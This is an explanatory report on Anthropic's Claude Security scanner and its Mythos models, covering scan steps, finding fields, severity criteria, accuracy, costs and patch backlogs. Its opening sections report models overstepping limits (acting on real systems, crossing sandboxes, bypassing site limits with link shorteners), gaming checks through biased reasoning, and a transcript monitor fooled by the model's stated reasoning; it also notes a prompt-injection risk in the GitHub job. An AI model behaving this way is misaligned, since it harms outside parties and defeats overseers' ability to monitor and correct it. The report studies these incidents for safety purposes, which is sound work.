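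Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had shown recklessness in pursuit of its task and biased reasoning, meaning that it interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

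Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A configuration error cannot explain the model's internet access in these tests, because AISI had granted it on purpose, as was then its standard practice.

More cases followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.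 But some of it occurred in tests or everyday use inside the company, so it is harder to attribute the whole problem to hacking exercises. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The July incidents are an argument for controlling what the model can reach while it works. TNW called them "the argument for handing out results rather than prompts", which is only partly right. Nobody in those tests was steering Claude towards a real company, so taking away the user's prompt would not have helped.

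### How much of this applies to a code scanner?

The most obvious difference is that a scan only involves finding flaws and suggesting fixes, while in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the model was prompted to attack something. Anthropic considers the behaviour seen in those incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

A follow-up test makes that less comforting. Anthropic gave its models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed-off environment they were working in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and the older public model Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%. But Anthropic deliberately made these tasks impossible, whereas a model running a scan can nearly always finish honestly, if only by reporting that it found nothing.

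How tightly a model is confined matters more than what task it is given. A model that can read one repository and reach nothing else cannot open an account on PyPI. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If so, isolation can prevent such incidents, but how the models behave without it remains a concern. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes new protections, including monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The post describes them as covering Anthropic's own training and evaluation runs, so a scanner that handles customers' private code would need something equivalent.

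Human approval of patches protects the customer's code from bad changes, but it doesn't limit what the model does while it scans. In the PyPI case, the damage happened in the middle of the task, before there was any result to approve.

A reviewer also can't be sure of catching every bad change, and biased reasoning could easily produce some. Anthropic's automated check flagged about 2% of Mythos 5's training episodes late in training for mild forms of biased reasoning. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model had reasoned, in effect, that the tests would not check something. In another 10.5%, it had explained away a failure, for instance by dismissing a failed test as an unrelated glitch. In a scanner, such reasoning could lead to a patch that passes its tests but leaves the flaw in place. That failure is probably more likely than a break-in, though less dramatic.

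The incidents also bear on Anthropic's promise to monitor the model's scope. One of its offline monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the attack almost at once, but Anthropic lifts those for Mythos 5. Whether a partner's product would detect a model straying from its task may therefore depend on which parts of the transcript the monitor reads.

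Some of the risk was specific to Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks one of its training decisions contributed. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, and another version without them. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable, and now calls that decision a mistake.

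Anthropic published this assessment 19 days after it put Mythos 5 into its scanner. Customers have since moved to Mythos 5.2, and the rates for the newer models suggest that the change made the scanner safer as well as more capable.

Partner products may need more care than Claude Security. A code scanner can work on a copy of the code in a closed environment, but a product that responds to intrusions needs access to the network it protects, and perhaps the power to shut down a machine or cancel a password. Even if customers never prompt the model directly, it would have access to far more real systems than it would in a code scanner.

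## What happens in a Claude Security scan, from repository to patch?

Companies had scanned code with automated tools for decades before Claude Security. A small hypothetical flaw shows what a language model can add.

An online shop lets customers log in and look at their invoices. The invoice number is part of the page's address, so invoice 1041 is at an address that ends in `/invoices/1041`. The code behind the page has two lines:

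```
require_login()
show(find_invoice(number))
```

The first line checks that the visitor has logged in, and the second fetches the invoice whose number is in the address. The code never checks whose invoice it is. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 can read a stranger's invoice, and could collect all of them with a short script.

A rule-based scanner catches many common mistakes by comparing code with predefined patterns, such as a database query that includes text typed by a visitor. In the shop's code, though, both lines are harmless on their own, and the flaw is a missing third line that would check who owns the invoice. A rule could flag all code that fetches a record by number without checking its owner, but it would also flag the shop's product pages, which everyone is supposed to see. To flag only the invoices, the scanner has to work out that they are private.

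Claude Security uses a language model to make that judgement. According to Anthropic, the model follows variables across files and reasons about which inputs the program can trust. In the shop's code, it might find that the page for downloading an invoice as a PDF checks the owner, which suggests that the viewing page should too. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Security*, contrasts this with pattern matching, which can miss complex flaws and raise many false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to the better conventional scanners, some of which also trace data between files. But rules for what a program is supposed to allow are hard to write, so a model probably helps most with flaws like the missing owner check.

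### The steps, and which model does each

In August, a flaw went from repository to patch in seven steps, and the later version has kept all of them:

1. An administrator turns on Claude Security for the organisation.
2. An administrator installs Anthropic's app on GitHub, a site where many companies keep their code, and chooses which repositories Claude may read. (A repository holds a program's code and the history of changes to it.)
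3. A user picks a repository and starts the scan. Claude reads the code, traces how data moves through it and notes possible flaws.
4. Claude goes back over each possible flaw and tries to prove or disprove it. It discards the ones that don't hold up.
5. Claude rates the remaining flaws and suggests a fix for each.
6. A person opens the finding in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which writes the patch.
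7. A person reviews the patch and approves it or turns it down.

Mythos handles the scan, from reading the code to suggesting the fix, although other models may do simple tasks such as listing the files in a folder. The patch comes from whichever models the organisation can already use in Claude Code.

Claude re-examines its findings to reduce false alarms. Suppose another part of the shop's program checks all requests and blocks any for somebody else's records before they reach the invoice page. Claude might miss this check on a first reading and report the page as faulty. When it then tries to disprove the finding, it should notice the check and drop the report.

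The strongest model finds the flaw, but a weaker one may repair it. This hardly matters for the invoice page, where the repair is one line. If an attacker can reach a flaw by several routes, a weaker model could close one and leave another open. The scan's suggested fix reduces this risk, because Claude Code starts from it.

Human approval matters even for an easy patch. If the new line shows invoices only to their owners, it also locks out the shop's support staff, who need to see invoices to answer customers' questions. Someone who knows the business would notice this at once, while a model that has seen only the code might not.

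### What a finding contains

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Security* lists the fields each finding now contains. For the invoice flaw, they might read as follows.

| Field | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Title | Customers can read each other's invoices |
| Severity | High |
| Category | Missing access check, CWE-639 (the standard category for flaws where changing an identifier opens someone else's record) |
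| Location | The file with the invoice page, lines 1 to 2 |
| Status | Open, with the date Claude found it |
| Assignee | The engineer in charge of billing |
| What Claude found | The page checks that visitors have logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs |
| Evidence | The two faulty lines, the PDF page that does check the owner, and the exact version of the code that Claude scanned |
| How the attack works | Log in, open an invoice and change the number in the address |
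| Why Claude believes it | Any customer account is enough, the numbers run in sequence, and invoices contain names and addresses |
| How to fix | Fetch an invoice only if it belongs to the customer who has logged in |
| History | Every change to the finding, newest first |

A resolved finding also shows whether a person or a merged patch fixed it, or whether the team dismissed it as a false positive, an accepted risk or a duplicate. The team can add a note.

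The list no longer includes the confidence rating from August. It now includes Claude's reasons for believing the finding, which are probably more useful because an engineer can check them, in this case just by logging in and changing a number.

An attacker who reads the finding could do the same. Withholding exploits gives no protection here, because the finding's description of the attack is already a working exploit.

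Companies therefore need to be careful about who sees their findings. A project's owner can give a colleague permission just to view findings, to update them and start fixing them, or to manage the whole project. But these permissions are separate from GitHub's. If an owner leaves the company, the project passes to someone else, who can then read its findings even if GitHub doesn't let them open the code.

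### How Claude rates severity

Anthropic publishes criteria for four levels of severity. Small changes to the invoice page would move the flaw through all of them.

| Severity | Criteria | Version of the invoice flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone on the network can exploit it without a login, a victim's help or special conditions, and can both read and change data | The page needs no login, and visitors can also edit the invoices |
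| High | The impact is serious, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or can do only part of the damage | The original flaw, which needs a customer account and exposes names and addresses |
| Medium | The impact is limited, and the attacker has to meet one realistic condition, such as having a login | The page needs a login and shows only a delivery date |
| Low | The impact is limited, and besides a login or a nearby position on the network, the attacker needs special conditions they can't control | The page shows only a delivery date, and long random codes replace the invoice numbers |

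The rating depends on how exploitable a flaw is in the customer's own code, so the same type of flaw can get different ratings at two companies.

Some cases don't fit the criteria well. Anyone can open an account at an online shop in a minute, so requiring a login barely slows an attacker, yet a flaw that requires one can't be rated Critical. If the invoices contain names and addresses but have long random codes instead of numbers, the impact is too serious for Medium or Low, but the criteria for High don't mention special conditions. In such cases, the rating depends on Claude's judgement and on what the team has told it about the system.

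### What changed after August

Anthropic first offered the scanner on 20 February 2026, as a limited preview called Claude Code Security (Anthropic, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders*, 2026). On 30 April it opened the product to all Enterprise customers as Claude Security, using Opus 4.7 for the scans. The additions included scheduled scans, scans of a single directory, and the option to record a reason when dismissing a finding (Anthropic, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026).

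Anthropic redesigned the product on 21 October, two months after the switch to Mythos 5, according to *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In August, a user picked a single repository to scan. Customers now group their code into projects of up to eight repositories, and Claude can trace data from one to another. If the shop kept its website in one repository and its invoice service in another, the programmers of each might assume that the other one checked the owner. Claude has to read both to see that neither does. Customers can also mark a repository as background, which Claude reads without reporting flaws in it.

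Each project also has a written threat model, which describes how the company runs the code, who can reach it and which risks the company has accepted. Claude drafts it from the code, the team corrects it, and Claude then uses it to decide what to report and how to rate it. For example, if only the shop's accountants could open the invoice page, the team could write that down and Claude should stop reporting the issue. The company Vanta wrote its risk policy into its threat model, and its director of security said the findings then matched the company's priorities (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*).

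Scanning is also continuous now. Claude reads all the code once, which takes several minutes to several hours. It then checks for changes regularly, though not on a fixed schedule, and scans them according to their risk and complexity. This suits a shop because any new page its programmers add could contain another invoice flaw.

Scanning only the changes works less well for getting the benefit of a new model. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Mythos 5.1 to 1 September, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Claude Security switched to Mythos 5.2 between then and early December. If an earlier model missed a flaw and nobody has changed the code since, Mythos 5.2 can find it only by reading that code again. Claude chooses between a full scan and a scan of the changes, partly by how much time has passed. The project's activity log shows which one it ran, so a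 team can check there whether Mythos 5.2 has scanned its old code.

The redesign also added fix tracking. When somebody changes the code that a finding points to, Claude checks the finding again and marks it as fixed if the flaw is gone, whether Claude Code or a person wrote the fix. "Fixed" refers only to the code in the repository, so the shop's live website may still have the flaw.

Anthropic seems to have changed how Claude Security handles flaws that return after being fixed. In the October text of Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a fixed finding reopened automatically if Claude found the flaw again. On the current help page, a returning flaw normally appears as a new finding, and the old one stays marked as fixed. A team that wants to know how often flaws return now has to match the findings itself.

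On 23 November, Anthropic retired the earlier version and moved most of its projects into the new one. Projects without an active schedule arrived paused, and Claude doesn't scan them until someone resumes them. A company that started its August scans by hand may therefore have a project whose findings nobody is monitoring. Anthropic also didn't copy the scan history or the date Claude first found each flaw, so customers whose projects moved may struggle to work out how long their early repairs took.

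### Why two scans of the same code can differ

Two Claude Security scans of the same code can give different results, unlike two runs of a rule-based scanner with the same rules. Anthropic calls the scans "stochastic by design". Claude decides what to read and investigate as it goes, and an early choice can change everything after it. In one scan of the shop, it might read the PDF page just before the invoice page and notice the missing check. In another, it might focus on the payment code and never compare the two pages.

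A clean scan is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the code is safe. Suppose a scan catches a certain kind of flaw 80% of the time, and a team thinks there is an even chance that its code contains one. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls from 50% to about 17%. A second clean scan would lower it to about 4% if the two scans were independent. But the same model does both and could overlook the same flaw twice, so the true figure would be between 4% and 17%.

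Likewise, if a second scan doesn't repeat a finding, the team should not assume that the flaw is gone, because Claude may have missed it.

A clean result can also mislead for reasons other than randomness. If the team limited the scan to certain folders, the result covers only those folders. Dismissed findings stay closed when a later scan reports the same flaw, even if the dismissal was a mistake. And if the shop's team writes in the threat model that only accountants can open the invoice page, and a later change opens it to customers, Claude may treat a real flaw as intended behaviour.

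Anthropic's documentation for the scanner's plugin version recommends regular scans, and suggests a second or more thorough scan if the first finds less than expected in a large repository. It also advises users to keep their rule-based tools. Those tools are better for a company that has to show an auditor the same check with the same result every month, while Claude is better suited to finding flaws nobody has written a rule for.

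### Who can use it, and on what code

Claude Security is still in beta and available only on the Claude Enterprise plan. In April, Anthropic said that access for Team and Max plans was coming soon, but seven months later Enterprise was still the only plan that included it. Since February, companies have been able to buy an Enterprise plan online without talking to a salesperson, which makes the Enterprise requirement less of an obstacle for small suppliers than it sounds.

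Anthropic must also be able to reach the code. In July, the hosted product couldn't read repositories on GitHub's competitors GitLab and Bitbucket, but now it can. A company that runs its own code server must let that server accept connections from Anthropic over the internet, which some companies with sensitive code will not want to do.

Claude Security also doesn't support the zero-data-retention arrangement some customers have, under which Anthropic does not store what they send to Claude or what they get back. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it or to deal with misuse. Cornelißen argues that this is significant for a tool that reads a company's entire source code and builds a threat model from it, and he advises deciding which repositories it may scan before turning it on. Companies that insist on managing their own encryption keys can't use Claude Security.

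Finally, customers may scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan. Anthropic had this rule from the start: CyberScoop's Johnson reported that testers of the February preview had to agree to it. The terms exclude open-source projects, except for those that are part of the company's own codebase. The shop may therefore scan the open-source payment library inside its website, but it may not scan a library it doesn't use just to see what is wrong with it. (Maintainers of open-source projects can apply to a separate free service, which Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced on 8 October.)

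The exception helps honest companies, because attackers can reach a flaw in a third-party library as easily as one in the company's own code. But an attacker could also copy a library into a repository and use the exception as an excuse to scan it.

### The plugin with almost the same name

Anthropic also offers a Claude Security plugin for Claude Code that uses similar technology. In July, Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* described how a team of Claude agents maps the code, looks for flaws and reviews every finding before writing a report. The user can then ask for patches but has to apply them separately.

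The plugin is available to many more people than the hosted product. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can run it, as can customers who reach Claude through another cloud provider. It also works for companies with zero data retention and for code on a network closed to the internet.

However, the plugin uses whichever models the user's account already has, so installing it doesn't give access to Mythos. Anthropic directs people who want Mythos scans to the hosted product. Even when the user has Fable, the classifiers flag some of a scan's requests, and Claude Code normally runs those on an Opus model instead.

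Some press reports confused the two products. Three days after the August announcement, Mboizi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* that Mythos 5 was available "through the Claude Security plugin". A company that followed this would have used the plugin to scan its code with an ordinary model such as Opus, and might have believed that Mythos 5 had found nothing.

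More recently, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) described a "Claude Security integration" with GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when somebody proposes a change to a program. The integration is a feature of the plugin, so it doesn't include Mythos either. It scans each proposed change, comments on it and can keep it out of the main code. For the shop, this would be the best time to catch the invoice flaw, before any customer could reach the page.

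Anthropic warns that anyone who can add text or code to a proposed change can steer the job's scan and make it run that code, a risk that the hosted product's fixed interface is meant to limit. It tells customers to use the job only where they trust everyone who can make such additions. In a public repository, the scanner's comments can also reveal a live flaw to anyone who reads them.

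## How many reported flaws are real, and what does finding them cost?

An engineer has to read every finding a scanner produces, including the wrong ones. The best public evidence on how many of Mythos's findings are real comes from Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source software, which used Mythos Preview. That evidence is only a rough guide to Claude Security, which now runs on a newer model and mostly scans private code.

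### Anthropic's open-source scan

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities of any severity. According to Anthropic, the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and reviewers checked 1,752 of those. Six outside security firms did nearly all of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. The reviewers tried to reproduce each flaw and reassessed its severity.

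| Result of the review | Findings | Share of the 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Of the reviewed findings, 90.6% were true positives, meaning real vulnerabilities. But more than a third of those the model rated high or critical were either false or less serious than rated.

Anthropic applied these rates to the findings that nobody had reviewed yet, and expected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in total. The arithmetic is simple:

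- 6,202 − 1,752 = 4,450 findings without a review
- 62.4% of 4,450 is about 2,780
- 2,780 + 1,094 is about 3,870

At the same rates, about 4,030 of the 4,450 would be real at some level of severity, and about 420 would be false alarms.

This estimate holds only if the 1,752 reviewed findings resemble the rest. A random sample of that size would probably be within about two percentage points of the true rate, or roughly 100 flaws, so chance is a smaller problem than how the reviewers chose their findings. If they started with the ones that came with an obvious crash, the others would be harder to confirm. If the remaining findings were only half as likely to be serious, the total would be about 2,480 serious flaws.

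A count of findings can also exceed the number of flaws because a model may report the same flaw several times. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the published totals fell in November, after the company found that many of its reports were duplicates.

The rates also can't be applied to the 16,817 candidates that Mythos Preview rated medium or low, since the review covered only the more serious ones.

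### Which findings count as real?

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws from Mythos Preview and other Claude models by 2 November. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German trade site, points out that only about 17% of the candidates had been reviewed and that the confirmation rate doesn't show how many of the others are real.

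It also doesn't describe most of the reports maintainers received. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to open-source projects, 3,225 of them without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

The definition of a true positive is also generous. A finding counts even if someone else has already reported the flaw, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. Anthropic says this is because the firms finish their review before the maintainers have seen the report. It calls the true-positive figure only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

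VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is suspicious of the rate of real flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck notes that the rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while Anthropic marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrew 419. These facts don't conflict under Anthropic's definition, because a duplicate is still a real flaw, even though reporting it doesn't help a maintainer who already knows about it.

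### What the curl project found

curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and its code runs in phones, cars and servers all over the world. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published his team's verdicts on two sets of findings from Anthropic's models, so curl is a rare case where outsiders can see what the people responsible for the code thought of them.

The first set came from Mythos Preview in May (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Stenberg had signed up for access but never received it, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. The second set came in November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

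| | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Vulnerabilities, in curl's judgement | 1, of low severity | 5, all of low severity |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |

The May report called its five findings "confirmed", though only the model had confirmed them. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about. In November, one of the 45 findings described the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

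Of the November scan's 45 findings, 11% were real vulnerabilities, while 41, or 91%, identified something wrong in the code. The scanner therefore looks excellent at finding bugs but poor at finding ways to break in. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

These numbers probably understate how well the model would do elsewhere. Before May, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easy flaws were gone. By November the project had also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings as low, while the firms' 90.6% applies to findings rated high or critical, so the curl result is a better hint about the thousands of lower-rated candidates. Many of those may be worth fixing, but few may be of much use to an attacker.

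Stenberg wrote in May that the hype around Mythos had been primarily marketing, because he saw no evidence that it found flaws much better than the AI tools he already used. But he considers AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and urges all projects to use them.

### Claude's severity ratings run high

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared the severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. He found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

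In May, Claude rated 27% of all its candidates high or critical. The share is about nine in ten among the findings that reach maintainers, because the firms deal with the most serious-looking ones first. The gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' implies that maintainers downgraded at least 44% of the findings Claude had rated high or critical.

In the May review, the outside firms downgraded a slightly smaller share, 31% of the flaws they had confirmed as real. A team that works through its findings in order of Claude's rating should therefore expect many of the "urgent" ones to be less urgent than rated. Claude Security may rate flaws more accurately because it also has the customer's threat model, but Anthropic has published no comparison.

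### What the partners found

The organisations in Project Glasswing mostly searched their own software, and their results seem much better than curl's. Anthropic wrote in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is strong evidence that the flaws were real, because people who knew the code thought they were worth fixing. But the figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show how many wrong reports Mozilla's engineers had to read.

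The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. The consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed 138 repositories in twelve days. That pace is impressive, but it doesn't show that the reviews were accurate.

The totals are harder to interpret. By late May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) gives the figure as more than 100,000, and BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of the Reuters story, reports that they were found between April and July.

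The partners presumably verified most of the findings themselves, each by its own standard, since the six outside firms had confirmed only 6,009 by November. The rise from 10,000 to 129,000 doesn't mean the search became thirteen times as productive, because the earlier figure covers only serious flaws and the programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June.

| Figure | What it counts | Who checked | Model |
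|---|---|---|---|
| 1,587 of 1,752 | Real flaws among reviewed open-source findings that Claude rated high or critical, to May | Outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | Mythos Preview |
| 271 | Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150 | Mozilla | Mythos Preview |
| More than 10,000 | High or critical flaws that partners found, to May | Probably the partners | Mythos Preview |
| At least 129,000 | Flaws verified in Glasswing, April to July | Probably the partners | Probably Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 |
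| 6,009 of 6,376 | Real flaws among reviewed open-source findings, to November | Outside firms | Several Claude models |

The largest figure is at least plausible. It averages about 645 flaws per organisation across 200 organisations, and Cloudflare alone found three times that many in the first weeks.

Tenable, a partner that sells vulnerability scanners, had 11 experts test Mythos Preview for a month, for a total of more than 500 hours. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the output as noisy and in need of heavy validation. Only a fraction of the findings were true exposures, though Tenable did not give a percentage. By true exposures, Tenable means flaws that an attacker could reach and exploit and that no existing defence would stop. This is a much stricter test than the one behind Anthropic's 90.6%, so both results can be right.

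Tenable also ran the same prompt on the same code more than once, and the number of findings and their severity ratings varied by as much as 30%. It concluded that the model worked well when purpose-built software guided it and an expert checked the results, but badly on its own. Claude Security supplies some of that guidance, including a second check of each finding. Tenable has a commercial reason to say that customers still need conventional scanners, but Anthropic gives its users the same advice.

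### Why there are so few public records

Public vulnerability records, known as CVEs, credit Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators with far fewer flaws than the 129,000 that Glasswing reportedly verified. About a week after the launch in April, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited its researchers or their collaborators, and only one, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, was explicitly linked to Glasswing. By 9 November, the number of credited CVEs had grown to 442, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026.

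The large total and the small count can both be true, for several reasons:

- **Private code.** Companies often fix their own software without publishing anything. A bank that repairs its own website has no outside users who need to install an update, so it has little reason to request a CVE. KIberblick notes that flaws that partners fix quietly never appear on Anthropic's dashboard.
- **Secrecy periods.** By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. A flaw found at the end of July could stay secret until the end of October.
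- **Slow reporting.** Anthropic has confirmed many open-source flaws that it has not yet told maintainers about, because people have to write and send the reports.
- **Maintainers' choices.** Some projects fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, or use GitHub's own identifiers instead of a CVE.
- **Missing credits.** The organisations that issue CVEs fill in the credits differently, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product with Mythos may credit only its own staff.

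Anthropic's open-source work shows how much these steps reduce the numbers. By November, the 5,087 reported findings had led to 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, and one finding can have both. Private software should produce even fewer CVEs, given how few come from software that anyone can inspect. Delay explains part of the low numbers. In May, only 88 of the patched flaws had either identifier, according to the dashboard as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

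The CVE count is therefore weak evidence against the 129,000, but these explanations don't confirm the total either. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about this early on in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic publishes a hash for each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from the report's text. It reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the text has changed. The hashes can't show that the flaws are real, and they don't cover what partners found in their own products.

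VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs, and took this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. That may be right, but the number would also be low if Glasswing had found the flaws before attackers did.

### The missing test of Claude Security

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a test of Claude Security running on Mythos 5 or a later Mythos model. Tenable has moved on to testing Mythos 5, but it runs the model in its own software. Anthropic reported in May that customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in Claude Security's first three weeks, but those scans ran on Opus 4.7.

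The biggest gap in the evidence is how many flaws are missed. Suppose a program contains 100 vulnerabilities and a scanner reports 20 findings, of which 19 are real. Its precision, the share of its findings that are real, is 95%, but its recall, the share of all the vulnerabilities that it finds, is 19%. Anthropic's true positive rate, the curl results and Tenable's complaint about noise all concern precision. The closest public figure to recall is Mythos 5.2's 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, but Anthropic ran that test itself, and it tested the model rather than the product.

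Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. Testers could plant flaws, or use an old version of a program whose flaws later became public, as long as those flaws weren't in the model's training data. They could also compare the scanner with human experts. If the experts find 40 flaws and the scanner finds 20 of those, the scanner probably catches about half of all the flaws. If it found 50 in total, the program would contain about 100. This method overstates the scanner's recall when the experts and the scanner find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

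A useful test would scan the same code several times and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which tool produced them. It would include a conventional scanner and a scan with Opus, so customers could see what Mythos adds. It should also report the cost of finding each real flaw, including the time spent on false alarms.

### What a scan costs

Anthropic charges for Claude by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include its reasoning. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, but a scanner reads far more than it writes.

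Prices have fallen quickly. Tech Jack Solutions gives the launch price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 arrived in June at less than half of that, so customers in August should have paid under $12.50 and $62.50, unless Anthropic had raised the price in between. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic, which is about a third of Preview's price. (A faster mode for members of its access programmes costs twice as much.)

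Token counts for actual Claude Security scans are hard to come by, so the following example is only an illustration. Take a program of about 200,000 lines, a little larger than curl, and assume ten tokens per line, or 2 million tokens in all. In a light scan, Claude reads the equivalent of the whole program five times and writes half a million tokens. At Mythos 5.2's price, that comes to:

- 10 million input tokens × $8 per million = $80
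- 0.5 million output tokens × $40 per million = $20
- Total = $100

The true figure could be much higher, because a model that works in many small steps may have to process its earlier work again at each step. A heavy scan might use 200 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens.

| Model | Light scan | Heavy scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $313 | $5,625 |
| Mythos 5 | Under $157 | Under $2,813 |
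| Mythos 5.2 | $100 | $1,800 |

Tenable's experience suggests that using Mythos can cost less than list prices imply. One of its analysts used more than 10 billion tokens of Mythos Preview in a month, which cost $41,700. That is at most $4.17 per million tokens, about a sixth of the list price for input. The likely reason is caching, since AI companies usually charge much less when a model reuses text it recently processed.

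Tenable multiplied the monthly cost by twelve to get about $500,000 a year for each employee who uses the model this way. That is a fair warning about running a frontier model all day but a poor estimate for Claude Security, because Tenable's experts were also writing exploits and taking apart compiled programs, which a code scanner doesn't do. Prices have changed too. If the discounts stayed in proportion, the same usage on Mythos 5.2 would cost about $160,000 a year.

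Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to help Glasswing's early partners with such bills, enough for about 600 tests as large as Tenable's at Tenable's average price. The partners' results therefore show what organisations can find when somebody else pays for much of the search, whereas Claude Security customers have to decide whether a scan is worth its price.

For most defenders, checking the findings will probably cost more than the scan. Suppose the light scan produces 50 findings, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each. The review costs $10,000 and the scan $100, so a free scan would reduce the total by only about 1%. Each real vulnerability costs about $224 to find if 45 of the findings are real, which is close to the rate in Anthropic's review, or $2,020 if only five are, which is close to curl's rate in November.

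## Can the flaws be fixed as fast as they are found?

Flaws in open-source software are so far not being fixed as fast as they are found. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws to open-source maintainers and learned of only about 530 more patches. Anthropic wrote in May that finding flaws used to be the slow part of software security, but that the slow part was now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

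### From discovery to safety

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview discovered that an attacker could forge certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity, and built an exploit to show it. A criminal with that exploit could run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. wolfSSL's maintainers have since released a patch, but a flaw like this has to go through five steps before users are safe, and a model helps with some of them much more than with others.

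| Step | What a model can speed up | What waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Reproducing it, for instance by forging a certificate | A reviewer who checks the result and reassesses the severity |
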